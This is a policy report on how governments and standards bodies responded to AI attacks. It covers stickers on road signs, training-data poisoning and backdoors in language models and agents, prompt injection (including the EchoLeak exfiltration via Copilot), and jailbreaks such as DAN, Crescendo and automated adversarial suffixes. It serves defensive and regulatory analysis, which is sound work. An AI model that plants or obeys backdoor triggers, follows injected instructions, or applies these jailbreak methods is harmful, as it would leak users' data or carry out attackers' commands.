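The UN's vehicle forum adopted Regulation 155 in June 2020, and it entered into force in January 2021. According to Autocar, it became a condition of approval for new models in the EU and the UK on 6 July 2022 and for all newly registered vehicles on 7 July 2024, which were 2,542 and 3,274 days after the *Wired* article. IGARR's *MotorcyclesEU* (2025) gives later dates for motorcycles, 11 December 2027 for new models and 11 June 2029 for existing ones. The United States, where the Jeep was recalled, does not apply the regulation, according to Automotive World's *Does the US approach to cyber security make WP.29 redundant*.

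UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires two approvals. First, an authority certifies the manufacturer's system for managing cyber risk, for up to three years. Then it approves each type of vehicle. To get this second approval, the manufacturer must assess the risks, including every threat on a long list in an annex, put proportionate defences in place and test whether they work. The authority tests a sample of those defences, concentrating on the highest risks, and can refuse approval if the work is inadequate.

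The annex covers the weakness that exposed the Jeep, since it lists "superfluous internet ports left open" among those that manufacturers must consider. It is much less help against stickers on road signs. It mentions interference with sensors and manipulation of the information they collect, but its example of manipulation is a magnet used on a gearbox sensor. It prescribes security controls and measures against unauthorised access for these threats, but neither stops a person from putting a sticker on a sign, which requires no access to the car.

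Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", which could easily include altered signs. A careful company would list them, add a defence such as comparing the camera's reading with a map, and then have to test it. But a company could also leave them out and argue that a sticker on a public sign is not a cyber threat to the car's electronics. The authority could disagree, but only if it noticed the omission.

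The two ISO documents help companies organise this work. The software company itemis distinguishes ISO/SAE 21434, which is a standard, from Regulation 155, which is mandatory. The regulation mentions the standard only in a footnote, as an example of the expertise that approval authorities need. ISO/PAS 8800 covers dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate outputs or errors in a car's AI components. It focuses more on problems like the snow-covered sign than the one with stickers, although a company could apply much of the same method to both.

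The newest rules are for cars that drive themselves. The UN forum voted for them in two versions on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. The global technical regulation can also work in countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but each country has to put it into national law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* records that the US representative planned to publish the draft for public comment, and that China was preparing more detailed national rules based on it.

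UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave about a month as the expected time to entry into force, which was too optimistic for Regulation 185. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than one-fifth of them do. It therefore cannot enter into force before 30 January 2027, at least 3,470 days after the sticker paper.

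Under the new rules, a manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, test its cars in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor them after sale. It combines the evidence in a "safety case", a structured argument that the car is safe enough. Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on this approach than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A manufacturer can therefore add a new attack to its tests without waiting for an amendment, but it can also choose tests its car is likely to pass.

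The World Economic Forum's April 2026 opinion article *AI is interacting with the real world* calls on regulators to require resistance to such attacks. The 2025 experiment suggests a basic test, in which an inspector could drive a car past each altered sign in a set ten times and record what the car does.

The new rules already require an automated car to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and such a test could use that standard. People recognise a stop sign with a few stickers on it and stop, so a car that drives through would fall short. But unless the manufacturer includes altered signs in its safety case or an auditor asks about them, the car could receive approval before anyone discovers the problem.

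## Data poisoning: named in law before anyone could test for it

An attacker can also poison a model's training data so that the model later misreads a stop sign with a particular sticker on it. The European Commission named data poisoning in its first draft of the AI Act in April 2021, but still no test can prove that a finished model is free of it.

### From one bad example to a hidden trigger

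Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a simple kind of model that learns a boundary between two groups, such as handwritten 7s and 1s. Their attacker adds a single training example, x_c, with a deliberately wrong label, and looks for the example that does the most damage:

maximise L(x_c) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ f(xₖ))

Here f is the model trained on data that include x_c. Each xₖ is a test example whose correct label yₖ is +1 or −1. An example adds nothing to L if the model places it well on the right side of the boundary, and adds more the further it falls on the wrong side. The attacker starts with a 7 labelled as a 1, changes its pixels slightly in the direction that raises L, retrains the model and repeats.

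The models learned from 100 examples. Adding one poisoned example, about 1% of the data, raised their error rates from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack needed hardly any resources, but the attacker had to know the training data, an assumption the researchers called generally unrealistic. They also cited research from 2006 on poisoning attacks against software that detects unusual activity, so counting from 2012 understates how long governments took to respond.

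A developer would probably notice an error rate of 15–20%. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a backdoor that is harder to notice because the model remains accurate on ordinary pictures. The attacker, a company hired to train someone else's model, adds copies of training pictures with a small mark and a wrong label. The model learns to associate the mark with that label.

In a test on handwritten digits, the mark could be as small as one bright pixel in a corner. The poisoned model misread more than 99% of marked digits, yet its average error on ordinary digits was 0.48%, slightly better than the clean model's 0.50%. The attack worked even when marked copies made up 10% of the training pictures.

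The researchers then trained models to classify stop signs with a small sticker as speed limit signs, and the models did so more than 90% of the time. When the researchers put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the model classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. After they retrained a poisoned model of American signs on clean Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary signs and 61.6% on signs with a sticker. A buyer who adapts a poisoned model can therefore end up with part of the backdoor.

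### Expired web addresses for $60

An outsider usually can't supply 10% of a company's training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues investigated how much an outsider could supply and what it would cost.

Many large collections of training pictures are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures afresh. If a website's owner lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the same addresses, and the list will still give the old captions. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million pictures.

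Far fewer pictures were enough to do harm. The researchers replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the list, in their own copy and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time and, in a second test, made a safety filter treat a chosen picture as obscene more than 90% of the time. To see whether people still downloaded such lists, the researchers bought some expired addresses and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned, but served no pictures.

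They also found a way to poison training data through Wikipedia, which regularly publishes copies of itself that developers train on. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the articles are copied in a predictable order. An attacker can therefore edit an article just before it is copied, and the false text stays in that copy permanently.

The researchers recommended publishing a cryptographic hash for each picture, a short code that changes if the picture does. Six of the ten collections they had studied adopted such checks. In a later version of the paper, the researchers listed three newer collections that still had none. A drawback of the checks is that they also reject harmless changes such as resizing.

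### Why 250 documents were enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned samples however much data a model is trained on. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control a certain share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they learn from more data. The experiment was the largest of its kind at the time, and the researchers came mainly from the AI developer Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre.

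The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the standard amount of text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

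The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever it read a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document opened with a little ordinary text, followed by the phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers measured success by how much perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, rose after the trigger. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

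The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's, yet the attack worked on both. A rule that capped suspicious text at 0.01% of training text would therefore give little protection. It would allow up to 26 million poisoned tokens in the largest model's training text, about 60 times as many as the attack needed.

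The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers trained a partly finished model to switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. In another test, they taught a finished chat model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely affected the attack.

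The study did not show that 250 documents could make a commercial chatbot dangerous. A model that outputs gibberish is a nuisance, and a more complicated behaviour might need more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted at the start survive realistic post-training, the later stage that makes a model a useful and safe assistant. They also did not test models larger than 13 billion parameters or try to slip documents into a real company's training data.

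Anthropic argues that the main difficulty for attackers was always getting their chosen text into a training set. It also thinks poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text before the defender inspects it. This only helps developers who inspect the text and have some idea what to look for.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined post-training in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They used models of up to 4 billion parameters to build AI agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text and used only clean data afterwards. When the trigger appeared, a poisoned agent could download and run a program the attacker had chosen.

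For the largest model, a trigger that looked like an ordinary file path and contained a particular company's name worked on 92.7% of test requests, while a rare string of symbols worked on 10.5%. Both figures count a request as a success if at least one of 32 attempts worked, so the success rate per attempt was lower. On a standard set of ordinary requests, the poisoned agents never issued the harmful command. Before post-training, the poisoned models of this size averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

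This is strong evidence that clean post-training does not reliably remove a backdoor. But 0.1% of the training text was 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as the 250 documents contained. The attack on the largest model still worked occasionally at the lowest share the researchers tried, 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens.

Poisoning that lowers a model's general quality seems to follow a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, did not study backdoors. They measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text:

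Δ ≈ C · pᵃ

Δ is the relative rise in perplexity and p is the poisoned share of the training text. C and a vary with the model's size and how long it has trained. The damage therefore shrinks as the poisoned share falls, whereas Souly and colleagues' backdoor depended on the number of poisoned documents. A developer who monitors only general quality could easily miss 250 poisoned documents among hundreds of millions.

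### What governments and standards bodies ask for

The table counts from 30 June 2012, the last day of the month in which Biggio and colleagues' paper appeared, so each figure is a minimum.

| Response | Date | Days | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's first draft taxonomy | 30 October 2019 | 2,678 | Nothing; it defines poisoning |
| ETSI report on the data supply chain | August 2021 | 3,319 | Nothing; it looks for gaps that standards could fill |
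| AI Act signed | 13 June 2024 | 4,366 | Measures against poisoning in high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| UK code of practice on AI cyber security | 31 January 2025 | 4,598 | Security measures and records of training data (voluntary) |
| ETSI TS 104 223 | 23 April 2025 | 4,680 | Security measures throughout a system's life (voluntary) |
| US and allied data-security guidance | 23 May 2025 | 4,710 | Checks on where data came from and whether they have changed (voluntary) |
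| ETSI EN 304 223 | December 2025 | 4,902 | Baseline security requirements (voluntary) |

The law looks much quicker if the count starts in February 2023, when Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider could poison a real dataset. The Act was signed less than 500 days later. But the Commission's draft came at least 651 days before their paper, so legislators had named the attack before anyone had shown that it was cheap. Ignorance of the danger therefore can't explain the years of waiting since.

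In a 2021 report, ETSI's group on securing AI examined how developers obtain training data and how to keep it traceable and intact, but set no requirements. The UK code, published more than three years later, says developers who train on public data should record where each item came from and when they obtained it. The code acknowledges that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. The records can't prevent an attack, but a developer can use them to check whether a reported attack reached its model.

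ETSI published its technical specification, TS 104 223, 82 days after the UK code. The specification has 13 core principles, divided into 72 more detailed ones, for five phases of a system's life (ETSI, 2025). techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* describes its successor, EN 304 223, as building on the UK code and earlier British and American guidelines. A standards body can evidently move quickly when a government has already drafted much of the text.

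Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* lists data poisoning among the risks EN 304 223 addresses. The standard has more standing than the specification because national bodies adopt it. Estonia's catalogue lists the standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), as valid from 31 December 2025 but links it to no EU directive or regulation. A company that follows the standard therefore still has to show separately that it meets Article 15(5).

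The most detailed advice on data came from security agencies. The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with two other US agencies and counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It covers the data supply chain, deliberately altered data, and data drift, which is gradual change in real-world data that can make a model less accurate even without an attacker. ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* (2025) lists the guidance's ten recommended practices, which include using trusted sources, checking that data have not changed in storage or transit, requiring digital signatures on revisions, encrypting data, controlling access and regularly assessing risks.

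These checks came at least 815 days after Carlini and colleagues recommended much the same thing. They would stop somebody who buys an expired address and swaps the pictures, but they would do much less against an attacker who publishes 250 poisoned documents before the developer collects anything. A signature can prove that a document has not changed since someone signed it, but the document may already have been poisoned by then.

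### Why a poisoned model rarely leads to a fine

To find a backdoor, an inspector has to guess the trigger. Each digit image in the 2017 experiment had 784 pixels, so an inspector could easily try a single bright pixel in every position. If the trigger were a pattern of four bright pixels, there would be more than 15 billion possibilities. Researchers have developed better ways to search, but a search that finds nothing does not prove that the model has no backdoor. Nobody has invented a test that can prove this, so the draft European standard cannot include one.

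Even when a poisoned model causes harm, it may be hard to find anyone to punish. Suppose a skin clinic closes and its web address expires. A stranger buys the address and replaces photographs of harmless moles with photographs of a rare skin cancer. A university's public list of medical pictures still has the old captions for them. A company downloads the pictures and trains an app, which passes its accuracy tests because the cancer is rare. Three years later, a patient uses the app and it labels her tumour harmless.

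The patient has probably never heard of the university or the clinic. The university published only a list, and the stranger may be impossible to trace. Once the AI Act's duty applies to medical devices, a regulator could pursue the company. The company would reply that it had taken appropriate measures, and the accuracy tests would support that claim. Without a record of what the company downloaded and when, the regulator might be unable to tell poisoning from an ordinary mistake.

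The same difficulty makes it hard to count real attacks. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for websites that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one match, but the new owner was only showing advertisements. Their data ended in August 2022 and covered only one method of attack, so the search provides little evidence about poisoning since then.

Spam filters provide better evidence. In 2018, Google reported at least four large-scale attempts over the previous winter to mislead Gmail's filter, in which spammers marked huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam". These poisoning attempts took place outside research, though they did not involve hidden backdoors in a language model. Google was well placed to spot them because it collected the reports, trained the filter and heard from users when spam got through. No single organisation has all of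 that information in the skin app's case.

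## Prompt injection: from a 2022 demonstration to standards work on AI agents

Prompt injection is easier than poisoning a model, which requires access to its training data. The attacker only needs a finished model to process text they have written. In September 2022, Riley Goodside, who posted his experiments with language models on Twitter, asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the request and output a taunt instead, and GPT-3 output the taunt. It did so again when Goodside warned it beforehand that the text might contain tricks.

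The software developer Simon Willison reported the demonstration on 12 September in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He also named the attack, according to Hackaday's *What's old is new again* (2022). Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection, a much older attack on databases, but had "no idea" how to beat prompt injection reliably.

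### Why a model cannot separate data from instructions

A language model works on tokens. When an email assistant summarises a message, the model repeatedly estimates

P(next token | operator's instructions, user's request, email)

The model picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text and estimates again. It receives the three items after the bar as one run of tokens. A developer can put markers around the email and train the model to ignore any instructions between them. This makes an attack less likely to work, but the model has only learned a tendency to ignore those instructions, and an attacker can look for wording that overcomes it.

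Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection after the language that databases use. If a library's website built each database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into the search box, a visitor could type a command of their own and the database would carry it out. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Current language models don't separate commands from other text in this way.

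Goodside typed his instructions himself, which security researchers call direct prompt injection. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the model later reads for someone else. Greshake and colleagues described this version on 23 February 2023 in *Not what you've signed up for*, and demonstrated it on applications they had built and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot.

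The difference between direct and indirect injection matters for policy because it changes who can respond. An operator can close the account of a customer who types in hostile instructions, but an indirect attacker may have no account, and the person harmed may have only asked for a summary. For example, a job applicant could hide a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview, and the recruiter would see only an ordinary CV and a strong recommendation.

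### From a blog post to official catalogues

The table counts from Willison's post, which made both the attack and its name public.

| Event | Date | Days since 12 September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper on indirect prompt injection | 23 February 2023 | 164 |
| OWASP's first list for language-model applications | 1 August 2023 | 323 |
| Warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre | 30 August 2023 | 352 |
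| NIST's first finished taxonomy | 4 January 2024 | 479 |
| Software-weakness entry CWE-1427 | 19 November 2024 | 799 |
| Publication of the EchoLeak flaw | 11 June 2025 | 1,003 |
| US request for information on agent security | 8 January 2026 | 1,214 |
| NIST's draft taxonomy focused on agents | 9 November 2026 | 1,519 |

Other start dates are possible. Preamble, a US company, says it privately reported the flaw to OpenAI in May 2022. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026), which summarises a report by the non-profit Center for Internet Security, traces the research back to 2013. That date may refer to a related attack, since the first paper on adversarial examples in neural networks appeared that year and the kind of chatbot that prompt injection targets did not yet exist.

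OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranked prompt injection first on its list for language-model applications, ahead of data poisoning. The attack was still ranked first in 2026. Although the list is not official guidance, it gave security teams a reason to look for prompt injection before most governments had mentioned it.

Less than a month later, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's advisory body on computer security, issued one of the earliest official warnings, cautioning companies against building language models into their services too quickly. The security company ThreatDown gave its interpretation of the warning in *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*, but the Centre later rejected the comparison with SQL injection.

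NIST took 2,139 days to publish even a draft that covered adversarial examples, but only 479 to include prompt injection in a finished taxonomy. It already had a draft taxonomy to which it could add the new attack. Prompt injection also reached a public system within days of its demonstration, whereas adversarial examples took years to move from laboratory networks to cars on sale. The AI Incident Database's *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) links Willison's post to an incident in which people hijacked a Twitter bot built on GPT-3.

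CWE-1427 is an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of software weaknesses that the US non-profit MITRE runs with government funding. Each entry gives developers and security tools a common label for a type of mistake. The title of CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", follows the pattern of the entry for SQL injection. It implies that developers could make the input harmless by handling it properly, which is now the main point in dispute.

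### EchoLeak: a repair to one product

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails, files and chat messages. An attacker could send the employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email together with confidential documents. It would then follow the instructions and put confidential information into a web address. The employee's software opened the address automatically, which sent the information to the attacker.

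Almost any data that Copilot could read on the employee's behalf could leak without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions, but the researchers got the email past it by wording the message as if it were addressed to a person.

Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May, 90 to 150 days later. The fix was made on Microsoft's own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the international catalogue of flaws in specific products. Microsoft rated it critical and said that no customers had been affected.

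Microsoft didn't need a regulator to order the repair because it alone ran the service, knew exactly which route the information took and could close it for everyone at once. The Jeep's open port was similar. But Microsoft closed only one route out of Copilot, and the underlying weakness remained. An official who saw only the catalogue entry could reasonably conclude that the whole problem had been fixed.

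### The case that no complete fix will come

David C, the National Cyber Security Centre's technical director for platforms research, set out the Centre's argument on 8 December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads experienced developers to expect an equivalent of the parameterised query. He argues that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in that way because a model only predicts the next token.

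Developers can try to detect injected instructions, train models to give them less weight, or mark outside text as data. David C regards all three as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has no such distinction. Blocking known phrases is especially weak, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. He advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

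He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The designer should therefore assume that the model will sometimes obey the attacker, and limit what it can do. A simple rule is that a model reading text from someone should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading emails from strangers would then be unable to forward bank statements, whatever instructions the emails contained.

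David C cites a design, published in 2025 by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, that builds this limit into ordinary software. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. Another reads the outside material but cannot use any tools. Conventional code tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks actions that break the rules. The second model may still misread an email, but it cannot add a bank transfer to the plan. This makes the assistant less flexible, since some useful tasks depend on acting on what an email says.

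David C's argument is convincing for current models, and he limits it to them. A future design might keep instructions and data apart, but his history of SQL injection suggests that such a fix would not end the problem quickly. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, and an effective defence was available, yet the attack peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of breaches.

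Prompt injection is a problem for laws that require companies to fix security flaws. From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require products with digital elements, including software, to go on sale without "known exploitable vulnerabilities". On a literal reading, no assistant that reads outside text could comply, because prompt injection is a known vulnerability. A more workable reading would treat each route to harm as the vulnerability, so a company would have to close a known route such as EchoLeak but would not have to build a model that no text can mislead. The Act leaves room for this reading because it ties its requirements to the manufacturer's own risk assessment.

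In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which it said supports a shift to continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. Under a rule written on that basis, a company would be assessed on whether it keeps finding and fixing weaknesses after launch.

### How often attacks work, and how many are real

Success rates depend heavily on how hard the tester tries. In January 2025, NIST's technical staff published tests of an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from late 2024. The strongest existing attack in their test set succeeded 11% of the time. After they developed new attacks for the same agent, the best one succeeded 81% of the time. A company that reported only the first figure would have badly misled buyers.

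Later evidence supports the same conclusion. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* summarises March 2026 filings to NIST, which cite success rates above 90% for attacks that adapt to the defence they target, including defences against both prompt injection and jailbreaks. These results show that a defence needs testing by someone who is allowed to study it first. The rates come from determined researchers attacking particular defences, so they do not show that nine in ten hostile emails would succeed against an assistant on sale in late 2026.

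Even a low rate can be dangerous, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each email has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, a filter that catches one email may catch similar ones, but an attacker can also learn from each failure. A regulator who sets a maximum success rate would therefore also have to specify how many attempts the tester gets.

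There is much less evidence of attacks outside the laboratory. The clearest recent case in the Center for Internet Security's report involves Amazon Q, a programming assistant. In July 2025, an update to its extension for a popular code editor contained a prompt telling the assistant to delete files, shut down servers and remove cloud data. Amazon's cloud division issued a patch two days after the update. The attacker had inserted the prompt into the product, so this was as much a failure to protect the software's supply chain as a case of prompt injection.

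Most of the report's other examples are demonstrations. In one, an email made an assistant write more emails containing the same hostile prompt, so the attack could spread like a computer worm. In another, instructions in shared documents or calendar entries made Google's Gemini Enterprise send out company data, and Google changed the product's design in response.

The short list of real cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare. In May 2026, more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents. The workshop found that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may not capture prompt injection, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. An assistant that forwards a file after an injected instruction uses valid permissions, so the log may look the same as if the user had asked it to forward the file. Incidents are also hard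 to reproduce because a model's outputs vary.

Exposure to prompt injection is growing. In a 2025 survey of 51 chief information officers of US states and territories, cited by Help Net Security, 82% said employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier. Protocols that connect models to outside tools also give attackers more ways to do damage when an injection succeeds.

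### What the United States did in 2026

On 8 January, the US standards agency NIST published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). NIST named indirect prompt injection as one of the risks and asked how developers should prevent, test for and monitor such attacks. It also asked how patching an agent differs from patching ordinary software. Comments were due by 9 March.

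The request covered only agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. It excluded chatbots and systems that retrieve documents unless they were set up to act autonomously. EchoLeak would arguably have fallen outside it, since Copilot was answering a question when the information leaked. An assistant that only reads and answers can still leak a company's secrets, though concentrating on agents makes sense because they can do more harm.

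The Technology Policy Institute, a US think tank, counted more than 80 substantive comments and found that indirect prompt injection was the threat respondents agreed on most. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), written on behalf of leading AI developers, called prompt injection "a currently unsolved weakness". The Forum and several security companies wanted at least one fixed control outside the model. This is close to David C's position, even though the Forum represents companies that sell the models.

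Respondents agreed less about what the government should do. Most wanted NIST to extend its existing security frameworks to agents instead of writing a new one. Trade associations wanted the guidance to remain voluntary. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, argued that "overly prescriptive or blanket" rules could hold back useful applications without making them much safer. Another association warned that rules designed around the largest companies could shut out small developers. These are good reasons not to prescribe a particular filter, but weaker reasons to oppose a requirement to test agents and tell customers the results.

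NIST published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) on 18 May, 130 days after the request. Respondents widely agreed that security worries were holding back the use of agents and that established cybersecurity principles still applied but needed adapting. They asked the government for guidance on how to adapt them.

NIST had announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February, before the comments were due. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists three priorities: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury expects that the initiative could eventually influence what government buyers and financial or other regulators require, even though its output is voluntary.

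The main result by December was a set of ten principles for identifying AI agents and controlling what they may do, which NIST staff and a MITRE colleague published on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that they call for minimal, temporary and revocable access, human involvement when the stakes are high, and records the agent cannot alter. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, a kind of limit that still works after a successful injection. But the principles appeared in a blog post, NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet all of them, and the detailed practice guide is still to come.

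On 9 November, NIST released a new draft of its attack taxonomy, written by Vassilev and colleagues. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on "Agentic SI Systems". SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI. The draft has a separate index of attacks on agents and is open for comment until 18 December. The taxonomy series began before both the request and the initiative, and this draft came 595 days after the previous edition.

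Other documents cover the response to an attack. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its main guide to handling computer security incidents to cover AI, and to write guidance on incidents involving agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is already finished, but its definition of a "control incident" excludes actions directed by an attacker.

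Eleven months after the request, companies had a summary of comments, a set of principles and a draft vocabulary. None of these specifies how well an agent must resist injected instructions. NIST could have moved faster on a smaller task, a voluntary test procedure. Its staff had already shown in January 2025 how to test an agent against attacks designed for that agent, and the procedure would not have required anyone to decide what score is good enough.

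### Whether existing law is enough

No binding rule in the EU or the United States appears to name prompt injection. Article 15(5) of the AI Act comes closest, and the European standard that would fill the gap is still a draft.

Laws can cover prompt injection without naming it, and a general duty to secure data applies to a new attack from the first day. Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires "appropriate" security for personal data, whatever method an attacker uses. If an assistant sends customers' medical records to a stranger because of an injected email, a data protection authority can investigate under that article. Companies have also begun to sue over injected prompts under laws written long before language models.

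The objection is that nobody has said what a company must do to meet such a duty. After a password theft, an authority can compare the company's conduct with established practice, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. For prompt injection, the National Cyber Security Centre says some risk will always remain, and Nextgov/FCW's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) quotes Vassilev saying that attacks are more numerous and powerful than the available defences. After a breach, a company can argue that no defence would have been certain to stop it. The authority can reply that the company should not have used a model for the task, and David C's advice would support that reply if the remaining risk was too high.

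The two positions conflict less in easy cases. Suppose a dental practice lets an AI assistant read every incoming email, open every patient's file and send messages without approval. An authority could find this careless without a new standard, because limiting access is one of the oldest principles in computer security. The case is harder if the practice restricts the assistant to appointment times, requires a receptionist to approve each message and keeps full logs, but an attacker still obtains a list of appointments. Whether its security was "appropriate" would then depend on how much testing the practice should have demanded from its supplier, and no authority has published an accepted answer.

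## Jailbreaks: from chatbot tricks to severity ratings and government tests

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by December users were sharing prompts that got it to break OpenAI's rules. The best known, DAN, or "Do Anything Now", asked the chatbot to play a character with no restrictions. Limiting a model's access to files, the dental practice's best protection against injected emails, does much less against a jailbreak, because the answer itself may be harmful.

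### Why role-play works

Developers train a language model to follow instructions and then to refuse some of them. A jailbreak exploits the conflict between the two, as Kumari describes in *Explained*. Safety training covers only some of the ways to phrase a request, but the model can understand many more, including role-play, translations and odd spellings. Suppose a school's chatbot is not allowed to write pupils' essays. It refuses when a pupil asks for an essay on *Macbeth*, but it might write one if she asks what an imaginary star pupil would hand in.

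Other jailbreaks take several turns. In 2024, Microsoft described Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and moves gradually towards a forbidden one, often in fewer than ten exchanges. A filter that checks each message separately can miss the attack.

These methods relied on human ingenuity. On 27 July 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which automated the work. Their program added a string of text, s, to a forbidden request, x, and kept changing the string to

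maximise P(answer opens by agreeing | x, s)

A model that begins by agreeing tends to continue. As with adversarial examples, the program used gradients to find promising changes, but it changed tokens instead of pixels. Computing gradients requires access to a model's inner workings, so the researchers used small open models. They looked for strings that worked on many requests at once, and these also worked on commercial models they could not inspect. Success rates reached about 88% on GPT-3.5 and 54% on GPT-4, but only 2% on Claude 2.

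All three models are now old, and a developer can easily block a published string, but the program could produce new ones.

### How well 2026 models resist

Many developers now add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check the model's requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic tested an early version in 2025 on 10,000 jailbreak prompts, and the jailbreak success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%, according to Kumari.

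Resistance to jailbreaks varies widely between models. Mediafax's *NBC News* summarises an October 2025 test in which GPT-5 withstood all 20 attempts, while two smaller OpenAI models failed in almost half of theirs. Two models that anyone can download failed in 97% of attempts. A developer cannot force people who download a model to keep its filters on. MLCommons, an industry consortium, tested 39 models, and all of them scored worse under attack than on ordinary safety tests.

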